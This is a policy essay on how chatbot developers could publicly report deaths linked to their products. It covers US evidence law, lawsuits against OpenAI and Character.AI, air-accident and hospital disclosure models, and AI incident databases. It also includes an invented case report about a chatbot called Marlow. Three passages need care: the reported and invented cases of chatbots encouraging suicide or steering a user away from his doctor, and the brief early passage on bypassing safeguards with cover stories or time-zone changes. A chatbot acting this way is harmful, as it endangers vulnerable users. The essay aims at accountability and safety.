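Alerts and age checks need other measurements. A company could stage 400 conversations in which a teenager is in danger and report how many parents received an alert within an hour. It should also report how often it alerts parents without good reason, since a system that sent an alert about every sad message would score perfectly on the first measure. After a user's death, it should also report the result of replaying that user's conversation on the new version.

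### Whether the details help people evade safeguards

Some details would help people get around a safeguard. A teenager who saw a list of the phrases that trigger an alert would know which words to avoid. Even the classifier's threshold could help a determined person, who could check a message against it with OpenAI's Moderation API before sending the message.

The five facts above reveal very little of this kind. Nobody can get past a filter by knowing that it failed in 9% of tests or that the company replaced it on October 3. OpenAI has already told the public that its safeguards weaken in long conversations, which is more useful to someone trying to evade them. Secrecy hasn't provided much protection either. According to the police, Luca Cella Walker got past ChatGPT's safeguard with a simple cover story, which needed no inside knowledge.

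A developer has better reasons to keep the full test set private. The conversations may contain dangerous material, and if they're public, they may end up in the training data of later models, which would then score well without being safer. The developer can publish a few harmless examples and give the rest to the outside tester.

Parents need to know about gaps in alerts and other parental controls, even if their children might read about them too. Common Sense Media reported that a teenager can get around Quiet Hours by changing the device's time zone. Some teenagers will try this after reading about it, but others had probably worked it out already, and their parents can now check the device's clock. OpenAI's help pages mentioned the three-hour delay for alerts only after Common Sense Media had tested the alerts. Until then, a parent who linked an account during a crisis had no way of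 knowing that the alerts weren't working yet.

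## What a lawsuit prevents a company from saying

A developer may have a coded timeline and good test results and still publish neither, because the dead user's family is suing. The developer's lawyers can argue that the family may use anything the company says as evidence, that announcing a fix looks like admitting a defect, that publishing an internal investigation gives up the secrecy of legal advice, and that publicity may prejudice a jury. Each argument is partly right, but they mostly explain why speaking is risky. American law forbids much less than the companies' statements suggest.

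### A company's own words as evidence

Courts usually exclude hearsay, which is a statement made outside court and offered to prove that it is true. A major exception lets a family use a company's own statements against it. Federal Rule of Evidence 801(d)(2) covers statements by a company's spokesperson and statements by employees about matters within their jobs. California's Evidence Code has a similar rule, but employees generally need the company's authority to speak for it. A post on OpenAI's website would qualify under either rule.

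The Raines could read OpenAI's August 2025 post to a jury, as the lawyers say, but the rule that allows this also covers vague statements and denials. A company can explain or contradict its own blog post at trial, whereas a fact it concedes in its formal court papers normally binds it.

A company can't keep the facts from the family by staying silent. In discovery, the stage before trial when each side must hand over relevant evidence, the Raines can demand the model version, the classifier's scores and the review queue, so publishing those facts gives them little they wouldn't get anyway. Publishing an opinion such as "we should have caught this" is riskier, because the family's lawyers could show that sentence to the jury.

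A mistake in an early statement also hurts a company in court. If it says in June that its classifier flagged nothing and then finds a flag in August, the jury will probably hear both versions. Labeling the June statement preliminary would help, but only partly.

Section 1160 of California's Evidence Code stops a family from using a company's expression of sympathy after an accident as an admission of liability, but it doesn't protect a statement of fault made alongside it. If a company writes, "We are so sorry about your son. Our system missed his message," only the first sentence is protected. The section covers words addressed to the injured person or the family, so a letter is safer than a public post. It also defines an accident as something that is not the result of a party's "willful action", and it isn't clear how a court would apply that to a suicide.

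### Announcing a fix

A subsequent remedial measure is a safety change made after an injury. Federal Rule of Evidence 407 stops a plaintiff from using such a change to prove negligence, a defect in a product or its design, or the need for a warning. The rule is meant to avoid punishing people for making things safer. A plaintiff may still use the change for other purposes, such as rebutting a company's claim that no safer design was feasible.

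California's version, section 1151, mentions only "negligence or culpable conduct". In *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974), the state's Supreme Court held that this doesn't cover strict liability, under which a maker is liable for a defective product even if it was careful. The plaintiff was hurt in 1964 when an International Harvester Scout went off the road into a canyon, and he blamed its aluminium gearbox. The company later switched to a stronger iron, and the court let the jury hear about the switch. It reasoned that a mass producer wouldn't leave a dangerous fault in place just to keep evidence from one plaintiff, because the fault would injure more people, who would also sue.

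OpenAI's later safety changes can be used against it more easily in California's courts than in federal ones. It faces a case in each over the deaths of Stein-Erik Soelberg and his mother. Daily Journal's *OpenAI federal wrongful death suit over chatbot role won't be halted* (2026) explains that the state case concerns whether ChatGPT contributed to her killing, and the federal case whether it contributed to his suicide. Both include strict liability claims. Federal courts normally apply their own rules of evidence, so the state jury could hear about OpenAI's October 2025 update on distress as evidence that the earlier model was defective, but the federal jury normally could not.

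*Ault* helps the families only if ChatGPT is a product. OpenAI argues in court filings that ChatGPT is a service, which would take it outside strict liability, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026). If OpenAI wins that argument, section 1151 would keep the families from using its fixes as evidence of negligence in the claims that remain.

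Both rules protect only changes made after the injury in question, so a company that faces one suit after another can't rely on them for long. OpenAI introduced parental controls in September 2025, five months after Adam Raine died and seven months before Mathias Habib did. The rules therefore cover the controls in the Raines' case, but in the Habibs' case the controls are ordinary evidence of what OpenAI already knew about the risk to teenagers.

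The rules also don't reliably cover the investigation behind a fix. Most federal appeals courts that have considered the question treat a report on what went wrong as separate from the change that followed it. A family might therefore be unable to use a new classifier threshold to prove a defect, but still be able to use the memo explaining why the old threshold was too high.

*Ault* gives a company a reason to be vague about its fixes in public. But vagueness gives it little advantage over a family that is already suing, because that family can ask for the details in discovery. Instead, it keeps those details from other developers, users, and families who haven't sued.

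### Publishing an internal investigation

Attorney-client privilege protects confidential communications between a company and its lawyers about legal advice. A related rule protects material that lawyers prepare for a lawsuit. If a company's lawyers ran the investigation into a death and the company publishes their report, it could lose this protection for the report and perhaps for some of the work behind it.

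Attorney-client privilege doesn't cover the facts. The US Supreme Court held in *Upjohn v. United States* (1981) that a company can refuse to reveal what an employee told its lawyers, but the employee must still answer questions about what happened. An engineer who knows that the classifier missed a message can't refuse to say so just because she also told a lawyer.

It isn't settled how much privilege a company gives up when it makes a public statement. In *In re von Bulow* (1987), a defence lawyer had published a book describing conversations with his client, and a federal appeals court held that only the published parts lost their privilege. California courts don't have to follow that decision, and the state's own rule depends on whether somebody has disclosed "a significant part" of a privileged communication.

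Companies that suffered data breaches have already faced this problem. After hackers stole its customers' card details in 2013, the retailer Target set up two investigations, one for ordinary business purposes and one to help its lawyers. A court let it keep most of the lawyers' investigation private. Capital One, a bank, relied on a single report that its lawyers had commissioned after a 2019 breach. In 2020 a judge ordered it to hand over the report, partly because the bank would have needed much the same report for its business. The bank had also shared the report with about 50 employees and four regulators.

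A chatbot developer could follow Target's example by having its engineers run the replay tests and write the public findings while its lawyers work separately on the defence. The family could then obtain the engineers' work, including drafts and embarrassing results, which is a real disadvantage for the company. But if a company has its lawyers run the only investigation and then says that privilege prevents it from publishing the findings, it has created that obstacle itself.

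### Publicity and the jury

The argument that publicity would prejudice jurors is the weakest. In *Skilling v. United States* (2010), an executive of the failed energy company Enron said he couldn't get a fair trial in Houston, where thousands of people had lost jobs and savings. The Supreme Court disagreed, saying that jurors don't have to be ignorant of a case and that the trial judge had screened them adequately. That was a criminal trial, with the defendant's liberty at stake. A company defending a claim for damages can also ask the judge to question jurors about what they have read, or to move the trial.

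California's rules of professional conduct bar lawyers from making public statements that are substantially likely to prejudice a case. They allow lawyers to repeat what's in the public record and to answer damaging publicity they didn't start. A timeline of dates and model versions is far less likely to prejudice anyone than the quotations in families' complaints. Publishing details of a dead teenager's mental health, as OpenAI did in its court answer, carries more risk.

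### Forbidden or only expensive

The table uses American law, mainly California's, to sort what a public account would likely include. A judge's order in a particular case could change any of the answers.

| What the company might publish | Does the law forbid it? | What it could cost |
|---|---|---|
| Sympathy to the family | No | Little, if it contains no statement of fault |
| Model version and dates | No | Little, as the family can obtain them |
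| What the classifier and reviewers did | No | The family can use it as evidence |
| A fix and its test results | No | Possible evidence of a defect in California's courts |
| An opinion on fault or cause | No | Strong evidence if it goes against the company |
| A report by the company's lawyers | No | Loss of privilege |
| The text of the user's messages | Often, without consent | Harm to the user's privacy and to other people |
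| Transcripts under seal | Yes, until the judge lifts the order | Court penalties |
| Documents the other side marked confidential | Usually, under a court order | Court penalties |

Liability insurance can be another obstacle. Many policies forbid a company from admitting liability without the insurer's consent, and a company that does so anyway may lose its coverage. Because this restriction is contractual and applies to admissions, a developer could ask its insurer to agree to a factual account.

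A company also can't publish a misleading account. Consumer protection law applies to posts about safety, so a developer that publishes only its favorable findings may face a new legal claim.

### How air accident investigators deal with lawsuits

Lawmakers have reduced the legal risk of openness in other fields. The National Transportation Safety Board investigates air accidents in the United States and publishes what it finds. Federal law bars anyone from using any part of the Board's report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Under the Board's regulations, this ban covers the report containing its conclusions and its finding of probable cause. Families can still use the investigators' separate factual reports as evidence, and they can question the investigators about facts but not opinions.

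If a plane crashes because a bolt sheared, the family's lawyers can use the factual report to show that it sheared, but they must hire their own expert to say that the manufacturer should have used a stronger one. The public can read the Board's opinion while the lawsuit is pending.

The Board also publishes a transcript of the parts of a cockpit recording that are relevant to the accident, but it cannot release the audio, which can contain a crew's last words. A developer could treat a conversation log in much the same way.

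Manufacturers and airlines contribute technical knowledge to these investigations, but they may not send lawyers or anyone who represents claimants or insurers. The Board decides what goes in the report. The report is protected in large part because the Board is independent, and a developer writing about its own chatbot does not have that independence.

### Patient safety work

Congress gave hospitals a different kind of protection in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. A hospital can send its analysis of an error to an outside patient safety organisation, which studies errors from many hospitals. The analysis is then privileged and confidential, but this protection doesn't cover the patient's medical record, even if the hospital sends the organisation a copy.

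An equivalent law for chatbots would still let the family see the log and the classifier's original scores, but would protect the company's discussion of them. Developers could then compare deaths frankly. But the public would not see these discussions, so the law could only supplement a public account.

The Act has also led to disputes about its limits. Florida's voters amended the state constitution in 2004 to give patients access to records of medical errors. When a family asked a hospital for such records, the hospital said the federal Act protected many of them. Florida's Supreme Court ruled for the family in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017), holding that the Act did not protect reports the state already required. A legislature that wanted to protect work on deaths involving chatbots would need to specify in advance which records stay available.

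### What happened when a hospital system owned up

Some hospitals have found that they can be open about errors without a new legal privilege. The University of Michigan Health System began telling patients about errors in 2001 and had its full programme in place by 2003. It investigated, explained what it found, offered compensation when it decided its care had been at fault, and otherwise defended itself.

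In a 2010 study in *Annals of Internal Medicine*, Allen Kachalia and colleagues used claims from 1995 to 2007 to compare the years before and after.

| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| New claims per 100,000 patient encounters | 7.03 a month | 4.52 a month |
| Lawsuits per 100,000 patient encounters | 2.13 a month | 0.75 a month |
| Median time to resolve a claim | 1.36 years | 0.95 years |

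Lawsuits fell by 65%, with a 95% confidence interval from 42% to 78%. The monthly cost of liability fell by 59%.

These effects are large, but the study had no comparison hospitals, and malpractice claims were falling across Michigan for part of the period. The researchers, some of whom worked for the health system, said they couldn't establish what caused the drop. A later study by Kachalia and colleagues (2018) is a better test because it compared four Massachusetts hospitals that adopted a similar programme with others that didn't. New claims and legal defence costs improved at some of the four, most other outcomes didn't clearly change, and liability didn't get worse at any of them.

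That is decent evidence that admitting a mistake needn't be disastrous, but it isn't good evidence that a chatbot developer would save money by doing so. Hospitals make these disclosures privately, to one patient or family, and offer payment if they were at fault. It is also usually easier to determine whether a surgeon left a sponge in a patient than whether a chatbot contributed to a suicide.

The main worry is that disclosure will prompt lawsuits from people who would otherwise never have sued. David Studdert and colleagues argued in 2007 that disclosure would probably increase litigation, because most patients injured by medical care never make a claim. Suppose a developer contacts 100 families, 10 of whom would have sued anyway. If disclosure leads 5 of those 10 not to sue but 8 of the other 90 to sue, the developer faces 13 suits instead of 10. Those 8 families may have good claims,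 so the extra suits aren't necessarily bad for anyone except the company.

Protecting apologies alone seems to do less. Benjamin McMichael and colleagues studied American states' apology laws for doctors in *"Sorry" Is Never Enough* (2019) and found no substantial reduction in lawsuits. Lawsuits became more likely for doctors who don't regularly perform surgery. This may be because an apology alerts the patient to a mistake without explaining it or compensating them for the harm.

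### The case against protecting companies

Families have a strong reason to oppose new legal protection for the company's own analysis, because it may be the best evidence they could get. A family can hire an engineer to examine a bolt after an air crash, but only the developer can run a retired chatbot model again. A law that hid the developer's replay results would therefore leave the family with no way to repeat the test. And if a company could make a document inadmissible by calling it safety work, its lawyers would apply that label to as many documents as possible.

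Separating facts from conclusions, as the NTSB does, addresses much of this objection. A legislature could protect the developer's published opinion about the cause while leaving the log, the classifier's scores, the replay results and every email from before the death available to the family. It could also make the protection depend on publication, so that a company that kept its findings secret would get no protection. The family would still lose some persuasive evidence, because a jury would probably find "our classifier should have caught this" more convincing from the company than from an expert paid by the family.

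A no-admission clause like the one for medicines would restrict families less, since they could still use the report in a lawsuit. None of these protections currently exists for chatbots.

### What suits bring out

Lawsuits have revealed internal decisions that no developer chose to publish. OpenAI has acknowledged that it didn't tell the police about the Tumbler Ridge attacker. Edelson PC (2026), the law firm that represents the victims, alleges in the complaints it filed in April that OpenAI's monitoring flagged the attacker's account for "gun violence activity and planning". According to the complaints, a safety team found a credible threat and urged the company to tell the Canadian police, but OpenAI's leaders overruled the team. OPB's *New lawsuits claim OpenAI execs put image ahead of safety* (2026) reports that new complaints in September partly blame public relations officials, including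 Chris Lehane, the chief global affairs officer. OpenAI disputes the complaints' account of its internal decisions.

These are one side's claims, and Edelson PC makes some of them on a page that also invites new clients. But the claims that the safety team wrote a recommendation and that someone overruled it are precise enough to check. OpenAI could publish a dated summary of who decided what without revealing anything about the attacker.

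According to the San Francisco Focal, the family in the Habib complaint alleges that Mathias told ChatGPT in April 2026 that he wanted to schedule posts to appear after his death, and that ChatGPT helped him. OpenAI had retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February. If the family's dates are right, a later model failed, and retiring GPT-4o didn't solve the problem.

Discovery can reach much further than a complaint. In the petition that led to the San Francisco Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026), seven plaintiffs' lawyers predicted "terabytes" of electronic data and testimony from numerous employees and experts. Discovery also exposes families. OpenAI asked the Raines for footage of Adam's memorial services, a list of attendees, and the names of everyone who had supervised him in the previous five years. Their lawyer called the requests "despicable". In February 2026 OpenAI said it seeks only information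 relevant to the case and the specific allegations. A list of supervisors might be relevant to whether adults had noticed the boy's distress, but it's harder to see why OpenAI needed the names of everyone at the services.

### What suits keep hidden

Most of what the two sides exchange in discovery never becomes public. They usually agree to a protective order, under which each can mark documents confidential and the other may use them only for the case. California's courts require a strong reason to seal a document that a party files to support an argument, but that rule doesn't cover unfiled documents, which are far more numerous. A family's lawyer could learn exactly why a classifier missed a message and be forbidden to tell another developer whose classifier has the same fault.

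A settlement can then end the case before a trial makes the documents public. In January 2026, Character.AI and Google told courts that they had agreed to settle cases brought by families in Florida, Colorado, New York and Texas. One was Megan Garcia's suit over the death of her son, Sewell Setzer. The court filings gave no amounts and contained no admission of liability. The companies also didn't announce any product changes as part of the deal, so outsiders can't tell whether the families obtained any. Character.AI had told CBS News that Sewell rewrote some of the chatbot's replies. No trial will test that claim or show what the chatbot itself wrote.

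Families can have good reasons to accept confidentiality terms. They may need the money, or want to avoid a trial about their child's last months, and a company may pay more for silence. Florida's Sunshine in Litigation Act voids any part of an agreement that conceals a "public hazard", which includes a product that has injured people and is likely to do so again. It is an open question whether this covers chatbots.

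A developer could avoid the problem by keeping only the settlement amount confidential. The two sides could agree on a timeline and a list of fixes, and publish both on the day they settle. The company would no longer have to worry about how a jury would see that family's case, although other families could still use the published account in their own lawsuits.

### Where the California cases stand

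On February 3, 2026, Judge Stephen Murphy of the San Francisco Superior Court coordinated 12 suits against OpenAI, including the Raines'. Coordination puts similar cases before one judge but leaves each family with its own claim. National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026) describes the suits as applying traditional product liability theories to a new technology. OpenAI supported coordination, but the Raines and First County Bank, which is suing on behalf of the estate of Soelberg's mother, opposed it.

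The Raines had sued more than two months before the others in the original petition, so they probably had the most to lose from waiting. The order paused all 12 cases until a trial judge took over, which made OpenAI's pending request for a pause unnecessary. It also barred any motion to force the other side to produce evidence. On February 27, OpenAI noted that the court had not yet assigned that judge, so the cases were still on hold.

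Judge Ethan Schulman now oversees the cases. At a July 24 hearing, the plaintiffs' lawyers said that about two dozen suits could soon become 50 or more, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). Swift expects that the litigation could last for years. MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026) reports that in August Schulman approved four lead lawyers and a six-member committee for the plaintiffs, and warned that he would replace them if they couldn't work together. Tech Justice Law announced three more suits in October, including the Habibs'. By December 1 there were 33 coordinated cases, according to The San Francisco Focal. The federal suits over Soelberg's suicide, Jonathan Gavalas's death and the Tumbler Ridge attack are separate.

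More than 15 months after the Raines sued, press reports give no trial date. Even a verdict may not explain much, because a jury decides who is liable and for how much, and doesn't normally give its reasons.

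## What the account should contain, item by item

The developer can publish its own account of the death long before the family gets a verdict, which may take years and explain little. The account should contain ten items. The developer can publish six within weeks and the other four once it has investigated. Only regulators, coroners and vetted researchers should have access to the underlying records, such as the full conversation log.

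The costs in court in this table assume American law, mainly California's.

| Item | What an outsider can do with it | Cost to privacy | Cost in court | When |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement of the death | Match it to press reports, so nobody counts the death twice | Low without a name | Low, if it admits no fault | Weeks |
| How the company learned of it | See which deaths the company probably misses | Low | Fixes the date from which it knew | Weeks |
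| Period of use and model versions | Test the same version | Low without exact dates | Low | Weeks |
| Which safeguards fired, and when | Tell a classifier that missed the danger from a flag nobody read | Low | Moderate; the family can use it as evidence | Weeks |
| What the company has withheld, and why | Challenge an omission | Low | Low | Weeks, then updated |
| Who is investigating | Judge how independent they are | Low | Low | Weeks, then updated |
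| Coded timeline | Build a test from the order of events | High if it is too detailed | Moderate | After investigation |
| Causes found, and how the company tested them | Repeat the test on another chatbot | Low | High if it gives an opinion on fault | After investigation |
| Changes, with dates and evidence | Check whether the fix works | None | Possible evidence of a defect | After investigation; urgent fixes at once |
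| Similar cases found by searching | Judge how common the failure is | Moderate; staff read living users' chats | High; may bring new claims | After investigation |

### Within weeks

Thirty days is a reasonable deadline for the first six items, and it is what American device makers get. The 30 days should start when the company has the four facts a drug case report needs. The company can meet this deadline because the details are in its own records and it doesn't have to explain them yet.

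A description of how the company learned of the death becomes useful once there are several accounts to compare. If a company learned of 19 out of 20 deaths through lawsuits, it is probably missing the deaths of people whose families never sue. The disclosure also carries a legal risk, because if another user later dies in the same way, that family's lawyers can point to the date the company learned of the earlier death and argue that it already knew about the danger.

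The company should label the first version preliminary and leave it online when it publishes corrections. It should send any urgent warning to users sooner, as a separate notice in the app.

### After the investigation

The remaining four items need more time, perhaps six months. The UK AI Security Institute and Anthropic took about three months to publish their analyses of the July 2026 hacking incident, and they didn't have to consult a bereaved family. A company that hasn't finished after six months should publish what it has.

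Disclosing causes costs a company more in court than any other item, mainly because of opinions on fault. A cautious company could publish its replay results without those opinions, and other developers would still have what they need.

The list of changes needs test results beside it, as the alerts that never reached parents showed.

To find similar cases, the company describes the failure in general terms, uses software to search recent conversations for it, and has reviewers check a sample. Most of these conversations won't have ended in a death, but they still matter. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) defines an incident as an event that did or could have caused harm. The search intrudes on living people who never agreed to it, so the company should publish only totals, including how many conversations its staff read.

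### For regulators, coroners and vetted researchers

The third group contains the complete log, the exact wording of any story that got past a safeguard, the private test conversations, the classifier's thresholds and the internal documents about the release.

Investigators need this material. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that public incident databases usually leave out the sensitive details that would show a cause. It separates what a report should include from what a developer should keep and give investigators on request, such as activity logs, system documentation and access to the system. The paper is about agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, but the division works equally well for a chatbot. The Federation of American Scientists, a policy research group, has proposed a similar arrangement for the United States, in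 which a federal agency would collect confidential reports and only government bodies could see sensitive system specifications.

Some research also depends on the exact words. *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* (2026) analyses how ChatGPT wrote to Adam Raine and to Zane Shamblin, a 23-year-old who also died by suicide in 2025. It describes a story that builds towards a death presented as beautiful and deserved, while the chatbot repeatedly assures the user that it is present, listening and watching. A coded timeline would reduce this to something like "chatbot expresses support". The paper relies on passages in the families' court complaints, so lawyers had already chosen much of its evidence. Researchers with the full logs could check whether the pattern holds in the parts the complaints don't quote.

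The company has to keep these records long enough for somebody to ask for them. The six-month starting period under Jools' Law in Britain would have run out before Bowen Wan's parents sued.

### A sample account

In this invented case, a company publishes the first part of its account four weeks after learning of a death and adds the rest in October.

> **Case K7Q2**
>
> **Published May 12, 2027 (preliminary)**
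>
> A man in his sixties who used our chatbot, Marlow, has died by suicide. We are sorry, and we have written to his family. A relative told us of his death on April 14.
>
> He used Marlow versions 3.1 and 3.2 for about nine weeks. Our classifier flagged four of his messages. Nobody at the company read them.
>
> We have left out his name, the date he died and what he said about other people, to protect his privacy and theirs. We have also left out any method, because it could endanger readers.
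>
> Two of our engineers are investigating with Dr Ruth Halloran, a psychiatrist from outside the company. We are paying her, and she is free to publish her own conclusions.
>
> If you are thinking about suicide, you can call or text 988 in the United States.
>
> **Added October 4, 2027**
>
> Day 11: He said he was a burden to his family. Marlow gave him a crisis line. The classifier flagged the message, but our rules did not send it to a reviewer.
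>
> Day 38: He complained about his doctor. Marlow saved a note that he distrusted doctors.
>
> Day 52: He said he might tell his doctor how bad things were. Marlow 3.2 suggested that he keep talking to Marlow instead. The classifier did not flag this.
>
> Day 61: He sent his last message. No system acted.
>
> We replayed the Day 52 conversation 400 times. Marlow discouraged him from seeing his doctor in 48 replies. Without the saved note, it did so in 6. We think the note caused most of these failures. We do not know whether he would have seen his doctor, or lived, if Marlow had answered differently.
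>
> On July 20 we stopped Marlow from saving notes of this kind. In 3,000 replays since then, it has not repeated the failure.
>
> Our software found 212 other conversations in the previous 90 days that seemed to show the same failure. Our reviewers read 50 of them and found the failure in 41.
>
> Dr Halloran disagrees with us on one point. She thinks our rules should have sent the Day 11 message to a reviewer.

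Another developer could test for this failure within a day. It would record in its own chatbot's memory that a simulated user distrusts doctors, have that user mention seeing one, and count the bad replies.

The account includes which version wrote the dangerous reply but not the day the man started using that version. The release date of version 3.2 is public, so a reader who knew that he got it on Day 45, for example, could work out the date of his last message and look for a death notice.

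The reviewers agreed with the software in 41 of 50 cases, so there were probably about 170 real matches rather than 212. Some of those users may die too, whatever the company does. *AI and Suicide Prevention*, a primer for the nonprofit Partnership on AI (Saltz and Leibowicz, 2026), quotes Robert Litman, a founder of the first suicide prevention centre, as saying that three or four of every hundred people at high risk will die by suicide over the next couple of years. If all 170 users were at high risk, that would be five to seven people. The company couldn't assume that Marlow had caused those deaths, but it would have good reason to look into any it heard about.

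### If the family wants silence

If the man's daughter asks the company to publish nothing, and no newspaper has reported his death, the company should not publish its account of the death. It should still fix the saved notes and tell users that Marlow sometimes discouraged people from seeing a doctor. The daughter has a strong claim to decide what strangers learn about her father, but a much weaker claim to decide whether users learn about a fault in the product.

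The failure could then appear in a half-yearly report covering several deaths: "In one case, Marlow 3.2 discouraged a user from seeking medical help after saving a note that the user distrusted doctors." That sentence leaves out his age, his sex and the timeline. If the company had investigated only one death in that half-year, it could hold the entry for the next report. OpenAI has started to publish related reports. It released its first one on teenagers' use of ChatGPT in October 2026, according to *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026).

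The company benefits when a family chooses silence, so it shouldn't suggest silence, and it certainly shouldn't pay for it in a settlement. It should also publish how many families asked it not to publish an account. Readers would have little reason to worry if 2 families out of 30 had asked, but if 25 had, the company should explain why.

### If the family wants everything published

Other relatives want as many people as possible to know. *'Tell Everyone:' A Man Died by Suicide After Talking to ChatGPT* (Cole, 2026) reports that Austin Gordon died at 40 after allegedly becoming emotionally reliant on ChatGPT, and that his former partner, Megan, wants to warn the world. The Raines chose to keep only part of their son's transcripts sealed, and OpenAI said it would follow the court's decision about what to put on the public record.

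In the invented case, the company should give the family the complete log, including the saved notes and any deleted branches. The family can then publish what they like. The company's own account could add the man's name and the real dates, and quote Marlow's reply on Day 52 in full, since those are the product's words. It should still leave out methods, final messages and other people's private details, because the family's consent doesn't make those safer to publish.

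The company also has to know who "the family" is. A former partner may have known the man best but have no legal say over his account, and his parents may disagree with the partner about what to publish. If close relatives disagree, the company should keep to the version without his name, because it can add the name later but can't withdraw it once it's public.

### If the link is doubtful

If the man had had the same conversations with Marlow but drowned while swimming alone, and the coroner couldn't decide whether he meant to die, only a few sentences of the account would change. It would begin, "A man in his sixties who used our chatbot, Marlow, has drowned. The coroner could not establish whether he intended to die." The replay results would stay the same, because they show what Marlow does, not why the man died.

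Wan's death shows how easily readers can mistake the order of events for a cause. Cara (2026) reports in *Seattle Woman Died After Following ChatGPT's Medical Advice* that she probably died of severe, uncontrolled seizures. The title accurately reflects the sequence her parents allege, but many readers will take it to mean that the advice killed her. OpenAI could publish the medical examiner's finding, state that the link to the taper is unproven, and still report the results of replaying her conversations.

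Sometimes the investigation will find no failure. If a relative suspected Marlow but the man who died had used it only to plan his garden, one line in the half-yearly report would be enough, provided that someone outside the company had also read the log.

### What the incident databases record

Several organisations have designed forms for recording harm from AI. The most detailed comes from the OECD, which runs the AI Incidents Monitor. *Towards a common reporting framework for AI incidents* (Perset, Aranda and Rispal, 2025) selects 29 fields from 88 candidates in four existing schemes. Only seven are mandatory: a title, a description, the AI's link to the incident, information about the person reporting it, supporting material, severity and the type of harm.

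| Item in the public account | Closest field in the OECD form | Mandatory? |
|---|---|---|
| Acknowledgement of the death | Title, description, severity | Yes |
| How the company learned of it | None; the form asks only who is reporting | – |
| Period of use and model versions | Name and version of the system | No |
| Which safeguards fired | None | – |
| What the company has withheld | None | – |
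| Who investigated | None | – |
| Coded timeline | None; the description could include one | – |
| Causes and tests | Links to the model or its training data; steps to reproduce | No |
| Changes, with evidence | Actions taken | No |
| Similar cases | None | – |

The OECD had good reason to require so little, because it wants anyone to be able to report an incident, and a grieving sister can't be expected to know which version of a model her brother used. But a developer does know, so it should treat the version, the steps to reproduce the failure and the actions taken as mandatory. Perset and colleagues allow for this by letting other reporting systems make more fields mandatory.

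Their field for the AI's link to the incident is worth copying. Reporters can tick several options, including "direct cause", "contributing factor" and "failure to act". The last one applies to a chatbot that kept chatting while a user described a plan. But the form has no box for "unknown", so someone reporting the drowning would have to choose "other" and explain.

The forms are less useful if nobody fills them in. In *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) tried to count the conversations in which chatbots encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicide or self-harm among American users. They began with two public databases, both built mostly from news articles.

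The researchers' software found 2 matching entries for 2024 and 12 for 2025 in the AI Incident Database, which volunteers and editors maintain. It estimated that the 2025 entries covered between 10,014 and 110,025 harms. The researchers found that only six of the 12 entries were about individual people. Three described safety tests, and three were composites, which covered a general pattern instead of one event. Two of the composites accounted for almost all of the estimated harms. One of these was based on OpenAI's statement about how many of its users show signs of suicidal thinking.

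The OECD's monitor listed some events more than once. It gave 77 matches for 2025, but 3 cases remained after researchers removed duplicates and composites. The monitor groups articles in a rolling four-day window, so a death in April, the resulting lawsuit in August and a hearing in November can become three incidents.

Three is also too low, because *YES! YES! I absolutely love this insight!* lists five suicides between April and August 2025 that led to lawsuits against OpenAI alone. The monitor may have put several of those lawsuits into one entry, which the researchers then removed as a composite. A reader could take the number of cases in 2025 to be 3, 6, 77 or 110,025, depending on the database and how carefully someone had cleaned it.

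A developer could prevent much of this confusion by publishing one account per death and labelling it and every update with the same permanent code, such as K7Q2. The code shouldn't contain the country or the year, for the same reason that European drug regulators hide their case numbers. General statistics should go in a separate document so that software doesn't process them as a list of incidents.

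Mengesha and colleagues then estimated the true scale from other sources, mostly OpenAI's published figures. They estimated that Americans sought support over suicide or self-harm in about 4 million conversations in 2024, and that 2.4 million of these were harmful or inadequate. For 2025, they estimated 4 million out of 12 million. The number of harmful or inadequate conversations rose, but their share fell from 60% to 33%, which suggests that chatbots became safer per conversation while many more people used them for this kind of support.

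The totals are probably much too high because the researchers applied failure rates from OpenAI's tests on deliberately difficult conversations to ordinary ones. The downward trend is more believable, but they assumed that every other chatbot improved as ChatGPT did. Google, whose Gemini is the second most used chatbot, had published no comparable figures by May 2026. The conclusion that use rose while harm per conversation fell had a weight of only 59% in the researchers' model.

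### The company that reports the most

A company that discloses harm can easily look more dangerous than one that doesn't. OpenAI published how many of its users show signs of suicidal planning, and partly because of that statement, a dozen database entries were counted as up to 110,025 harms. Google published nothing similar about Gemini and added nothing to the count.

Publishing accounts of deaths would make a company that looks for cases seem more dangerous than one that doesn't. Suppose two companies each have 100 million users and equally safe chatbots. The first has a form for bereaved relatives, searches for similar cases and publishes 20 accounts in a year. The second waits for lawsuits and publishes three. Journalists will compare the two totals, and lawyers will read the first company's accounts more closely because they contain more information.

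This objection is largely right about a company that acts alone. Explaining the numbers helps a little, and each company should say how it looks for deaths and how many people use its product. But it would be better for companies to start together and follow the same rules, ideally because a law requires it. They already discuss the subject with each other. In March 2026, Partnership on AI brought more than 50 people, including staff from several leading AI companies, to OpenAI's New York offices for two days to discuss suicide prevention. Participants could use what they heard but couldn't say who had said it. Saltz and Leibowicz write that legal worries and competition otherwise limit what the companies share.

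Developers can admit a failure to a rival more easily if they do it privately. But users still can't find out whether their own chatbot has the fault, so private sharing can only be a first step.

Silence also has drawbacks for the developer. When OpenAI publishes nothing about a death, the public gets its facts from the family's complaint. If a company published its flags, versions and replay results, the first news story would at least include the company's own evidence, some of which would help it.

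### Letting the developer investigate itself

A developer has reasons to be lenient when it investigates itself. Its staff may have approved the product that failed, and it chooses which tests to run and can stop looking once it finds a cause it likes. The only finding Character.AI published about Sewell Setzer's conversations helped its defence.

CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, wants governments to set up an independent agency to investigate AI incidents, partly because some facts won't be apparent when a company first files its report. Such an agency would be better than anything a company could arrange for itself, because it could compare cases across developers, as air accident investigators do, and a family could trust it more easily. But no country has one for deaths linked to chatbots, and even a well-funded agency would need the developer's engineers to run a retired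 model.

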